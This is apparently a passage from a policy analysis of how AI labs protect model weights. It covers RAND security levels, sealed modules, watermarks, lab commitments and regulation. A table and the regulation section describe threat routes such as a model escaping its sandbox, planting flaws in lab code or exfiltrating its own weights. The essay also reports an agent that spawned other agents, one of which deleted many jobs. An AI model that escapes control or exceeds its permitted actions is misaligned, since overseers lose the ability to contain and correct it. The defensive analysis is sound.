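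### Full isolation and sealed modules

At SL5, the weights of models not in production use stay on a network with no outside connection. Several people must review anything that leaves the network, including paper, and the storage devices that staff use for transfers may hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. No more than 50 gigabytes in total may leave in a month. For a two-terabyte model, this limit is looser than the one at SL4, but people examine each transfer.

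Physical protection increases along with isolation. At SL3, anyone entering from a public area has to pass at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints to reach the machines, and guards search the premises for intruders about every hour. At SL4, nobody may take a phone or laptop near the machines, and even two people acting together need further approval to get in. At SL5, there are armed guards, nobody works on the system alone, and staff inspect every device about once a week for drill holes or swapped cables.

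This would stop nearly all remote attacks, and it would work as well against a model as against a human hacker. It would also be very unpleasant to work with. If an important system failed, engineers could not plug in an outside device to find the fault. Researchers would have to travel to the machines.

An isolated network can't serve customers, so for models in use RAND proposes a sealed hardware module that holds the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but has no function for releasing them. Banks and internet authorities already protect their most important keys in similar devices. RAND thinks this approach would be far more robust than its other recommendations, because no employee or group of employees could get at the weights and there would be less room for configuration mistakes.

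No tamper-proof module for large AI models existed in 2024. A frontier model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, and it is unclear how to let them do so quickly without creating a way to steal the weights. In 2026, *AI Security Priorities* ranked designing and building such a module eighth in importance, so labs evidently can't buy one yet.

### Tracing a copy after the theft

A forensic watermark is a hidden signature in the weights that doesn't noticeably change how the model behaves. If the lab gives each copy a different watermark, it can tell from a stolen model where and when the theft took place. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that records the data centre and the time. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after fine-tuning the model.

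The paper calls the watermark effective and cheap, and recommends it over the other defences tested. It is certainly cheap, but its effectiveness is less certain, because the tests covered only one layer of a small model and did not include deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

The lab also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the signature. That is easy if someone posts them online, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, when a watermark might have identified which recipient leaked them. The lab would have nothing to examine if a foreign intelligence service ran its copy in secret. Watermarks are therefore most likely to help against leaks by customers, contractors and employees, who may be deterred if they know the lab can trace a copy to them.

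### Routes and measures

The table matches the main routes to the weights with the measures that address them most directly.

| Route | Measures that address it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider exploits a software flaw | Few copies, separate networks, approved software, egress limits | States with many zero-days |
| Outsider uses a stolen login | Physical security keys, approved devices and locations, hourly logins, multi-party approval | An attacker who controls an approved device |
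| Supplier or cloud employee reaches the machines | Dedicated machines, encryption, confidential computing | Flaws in the protected hardware |
| Thief takes a disk or tampers with a server | Encryption, guards, device bans, sealed modules | Weights in use on chips without physical protection; sealed modules do not exist yet |
| Insider misuses permission | Restricted interfaces, output quotas, multi-party approval, monitoring | Several insiders working together |
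| Model breaks out of its sandbox | Containment tests, separate networks, hardware caps, automatic blocking | A rogue internal deployment, which doesn't need to move the weights out |
| Model plants a flaw in the lab's code | Code review, proofs, caps that software can't change | Flaws in the code that protected hardware is allowed to run |
| Attacker hides weights in the model's answers | Output verification, egress limits | Thefts faster than the lab's response |
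| Competitor distils the model | Monitoring of accounts and questions | Measures that guard the stored weights don't apply |
| Someone passes on a copy they received legitimately | Watermarks, fewer copies outside the lab | Copies that the new owner keeps secret |

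## How much security is enough, and who checks it

OpenAI and Anthropic do not have enough of these measures to keep out a skilled state, according to security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026. Faisal writes that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both companies were at or just below SL3. A lab at that level can probably stop a criminal gang but can't count on stopping a government's hackers.

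### A rating from outside

Mehta puts both companies below SL3, which is a slightly harsher assessment than in other accounts of the story. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the labs say about the risks and what they spend on security. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

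Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews, saying RAND did them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This objection is serious because an outsider can't see how many exceptions a lab makes to its two-party approval, or how quickly its staff respond to an alarm, so the rating could be too harsh or too lenient.

But Anthropic's own disclosures also seem to fit the description "at or just below SL3." Its August 2026 *Risk Report* put sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks out of scope. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders with significant access as well as gangs, so the first exclusion alone would leave Anthropic a little short of it. On the other hand, Anthropic lets only approved software run on employees' devices, which *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on internal models, counts as an SL4 measure.

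OpenAI has published less about how it guards its weights. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described how three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used a commercial model to break into the company. SL3 is meant to stop ten professionals, a much stronger force than these three. But SL3 is a standard for protecting weights, and an attacker can break into a company's systems without reaching the weights.

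Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. According to rud.is, it reasons that each new data centre gives attackers another place to attack, some providers are less secure than others, and models are improving faster than defences. It also expects theft to become more tempting as labs close off alternatives such as distillation.

### What the labs have promised

All three leading American labs tie stricter security to what a model can do, but they differ in how much they specify.

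| Company | What triggers stricter security | Strictest standard it names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with biological or chemical weapons; automation of AI research | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | Whether Anthropic will meet it if others don't |
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability in certain dangerous fields | Extra safeguards during development, for Critical models | Which safeguards, and by when |
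| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons or cyberattacks; faster or automated AI research | SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | Whether it will follow if others don't |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists, for each dangerous ability, what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends roughly SL4 security across the industry but commits Anthropic only to protections at least as strong as its present ones.

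The gap is similar for models that could automate AI research. The industry standard for these models again includes roughly SL4, along with controls on every employee up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

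Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It dropped that promise because a careful lab that paused might leave the lead to careless ones. It says it will keep to the stricter standard if it is confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies extra safeguards to a model that has reached Critical capability, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, even if the company never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports this principle but says the details are vague or missing. It also points out that a lab may never evaluate some internal models, so nothing would trigger the rule for them. The essay predates the monitoring rules that OpenAI published in August.

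Google DeepMind set out the most specific standard. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL3 for a model that had substantially sped up AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate a research team's work. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind did not commit to meeting its standard alone, and said its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones.

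### Is SL4 enough for a model that does research?

None of these policies requires SL5. One reason to go further is that, as Banerjee argued, a country that stole a model capable of speeding up AI research might overtake the leader. That would give it reason to mount one of its few top-priority operations, and SL4 should stop only standard ones. The members of the RAND team who called for a national sprint towards SL5 want the work to begin before labs have such models.

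The dates support them. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its main programme for hardening its systems aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027, not to reach SL5. RAND estimated in 2024 that the most demanding measures would take around five years, which would mean 2029.

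Anthropic will consider the research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress in AI has doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. By then a thief would already want the model. A lab that needs years to put security in place would be too late if it waited until then to start, so it has to act on a forecast of when a model will cross the threshold.

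Labs can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic did with this one between its February and August risk reports. Mowshowitz finds the new wording acceptable, but expects any frontier lab to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it without seeming harmful. He also expects labs to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds don't cover. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have so far made good decisions about what to release.

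The evidence about attackers is the weakest part of the case for SL5. No public source shows a state making theft of a frontier model a top priority. But the incentive to break into a lab is growing, and not only because of the weights. According to Faisal, the National Security Agency warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. A state might spend years getting into a lab for those discoveries too.

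Anthropic suggests in its industry recommendations that labs could manage with less security if countries and companies were bound by a credible safety agreement. Members would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights, so labs would need to defend only against the strongest attackers outside the agreement. This could save a great deal of money, but a country could sign and keep stealing. State intrusions often go undetected for years, so its partners might not find out until the theft no longer mattered.

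### Weights in constant use

Some critics of SL5 accept the danger but doubt that any lab could work under it. Unlike gold in a bank vault, a lab's weights can't be locked away for years. They have to run on thousands of chips all day, for customers who expect immediate answers and researchers who keep changing the code. RAND took a similar view of internet-connected models in 2024.

Anthropic's experience partly supports the critics. In May 2026, after initial discussions, the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security, and it planned to run some models for use in isolated environments soon. The prototype makes isolation look more feasible than it did in May, but Anthropic did not focus on matching physical security, and prototypes leave out most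 of the exceptions that a working company has to handle.

Anthropic has also built a prototype for connected systems. It runs on the company's live services and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights, much like the output check that Rinberg and colleagues proposed. While developing it, Anthropic began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. This is encouraging evidence that a lab can verify a model's output at scale, but Anthropic has not said how much hidden data a thief could still get past the check.

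*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes, as a compromise, that a lab start by protecting the internal models that pose more risk than its best public one. These include versions without safeguards, versions that researchers have trained to misbehave, and models with access to the systems that train other models. The lab would list all its internal models, automatically pick out those that need a full risk assessment, and protect the dangerous ones against at least OC4. It could then learn from protecting a few models before changing the whole company.

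This is probably the most practical of the proposals, especially for experimental models that only a few people use. It would be harder to apply to a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company keeps for internal use. The internal model a state would most like to steal may also be the one researchers use all day, so isolating it could disrupt work almost as much as isolating the whole research department.

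### What strict security costs

Anthropic built its prototype environments partly to test how much they would reduce productivity, but its roadmap gives no figure. Without one, it is hard to judge whether SL5 would cripple a lab or be manageable.

There is some evidence that security projects compete for resources. In May, Anthropic postponed the deadline for its prototype from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for more ordinary improvements, which it expected to do more for safety in the short term. This was reasonable for a company with many small gaps to close, but it shows how work on the top levels can be delayed repeatedly even at a lab that wants to do it.

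Staff also have to accept the rules. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that proposals that ignore these burdens will lead to more inertia. It recommends asking employees how stricter security would affect what work they would want to do and where, and suggests counselling and flexible working for security and safety teams. Researchers who can get a job elsewhere have little reason to put up with armed guards and a room without phones unless they find the purpose convincing.

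Lost research time matters less if every lab loses it. Anthropic argues that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance, and supports a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier development. A company with this view can hardly reject strict security merely because it slows research, though it can still object to being the only one that slows down.

The worry about outside scrutiny is harder to answer. Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, so outsiders can't judge those protections either. It is sensible to keep a particular weakness secret, since publishing it would help a thief. But secrecy can also hide a lab's failure to fix the weakness, unless someone independent is allowed to check.

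### What companies can't do alone

Part of the argument for government help is that companies can't match a state's resources. Anthropic wrote in February that some of the safeguards it had once imagined for later models, such as strong protection against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone.

If one lab spends heavily on security and its competitors don't, it pays the whole cost for a fairly small public benefit, which is another good reason for a government to set a minimum for everyone. Suppose three labs had equally capable models, and thieves had a 20% chance of stealing from each one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft would be about 49%. If one lab cut its own risk to 2%, that chance would fall only to about 37%, because thieves could still steal from the other two. If all three labs cut their risk to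 2%, it would fall to about 6%.

Neuberger thinks the labs could do much more and that governments should require them to. Governments could require what companies can already do and still help with the rest. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic, each valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, can afford to fund much of the missing security research themselves.

A government agency that helps guard the weights could more easily take them. Government agencies also lose secrets, as the suspected Chinese breach of FBI and CIA networks suggests. Their help would probably make theft from an AI lab harder, but there is little public evidence about how much harder.

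### What the rules require

So far, governments mostly ask labs to describe their security rather than reach a particular level. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most of the measures were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't set a security level, so a company can comply by setting itself a modest standard and meeting it.

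Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency quietly copied a frontier model and used it for research, the theft would not count. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends a broader definition that includes any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights. This would be a considerable improvement, because the authorities need to know about a theft before anyone uses the copy to cause harm.

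The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats self-exfiltration, in which a model takes its own weights, as a form of insider threat and lists sandboxes among the measures against it. A company that signs the code must report a serious security breach, including exfiltration or self-exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning of it. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, since their theft would add little danger.

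Signing the code is voluntary, but the code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory chooses which attackers it aims to stop, but these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. Anthropic has signed but excludes sophisticated insiders, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the code. Under a looser reading, controls that only hinder them might be enough. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, has separate parts on security measures and independent external assessors.

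The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

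### Who gets to look

Labs have good reason to want such checks because their own assessments have missed important things. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of one risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reported that the earlier assessment had not considered the platforms through which outside workers rate Anthropic's models. The contractors had exploited these platforms to reach Mythos Preview.

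A lab also can't review what it didn't record. The August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on machines with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. According to rud.is, Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes this was an honest mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. It aims to have comprehensive central records of its critical AI development by January 2027.

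Outside reviewers have so far rarely had both enough independence and enough access. RAND rated Anthropic without seeing its systems. METR reviewed part of the August report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review of the report but did not.

Congress can question AI companies about their security, but it has to rely on their answers. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the hacking-test incidents, which Anthropic found only after OpenAI's disclosure.

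Anthropic now plans to embed independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than outsiders usually get. It has promised a policy proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence. The evaluators would also be insiders, so they would need the same limits on copying the weights as everyone else.

Evaluators could test security as well as read documents. For its safeguards against biological weapons, Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with people competing for rewards. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, taking 24 to 48 hours for each. Anthropic's roadmap reports no comparable test of its weight security. An independent team could run one by trying to steal a dummy file, then tell the auditors how far the team got and how long the lab took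 to notice.
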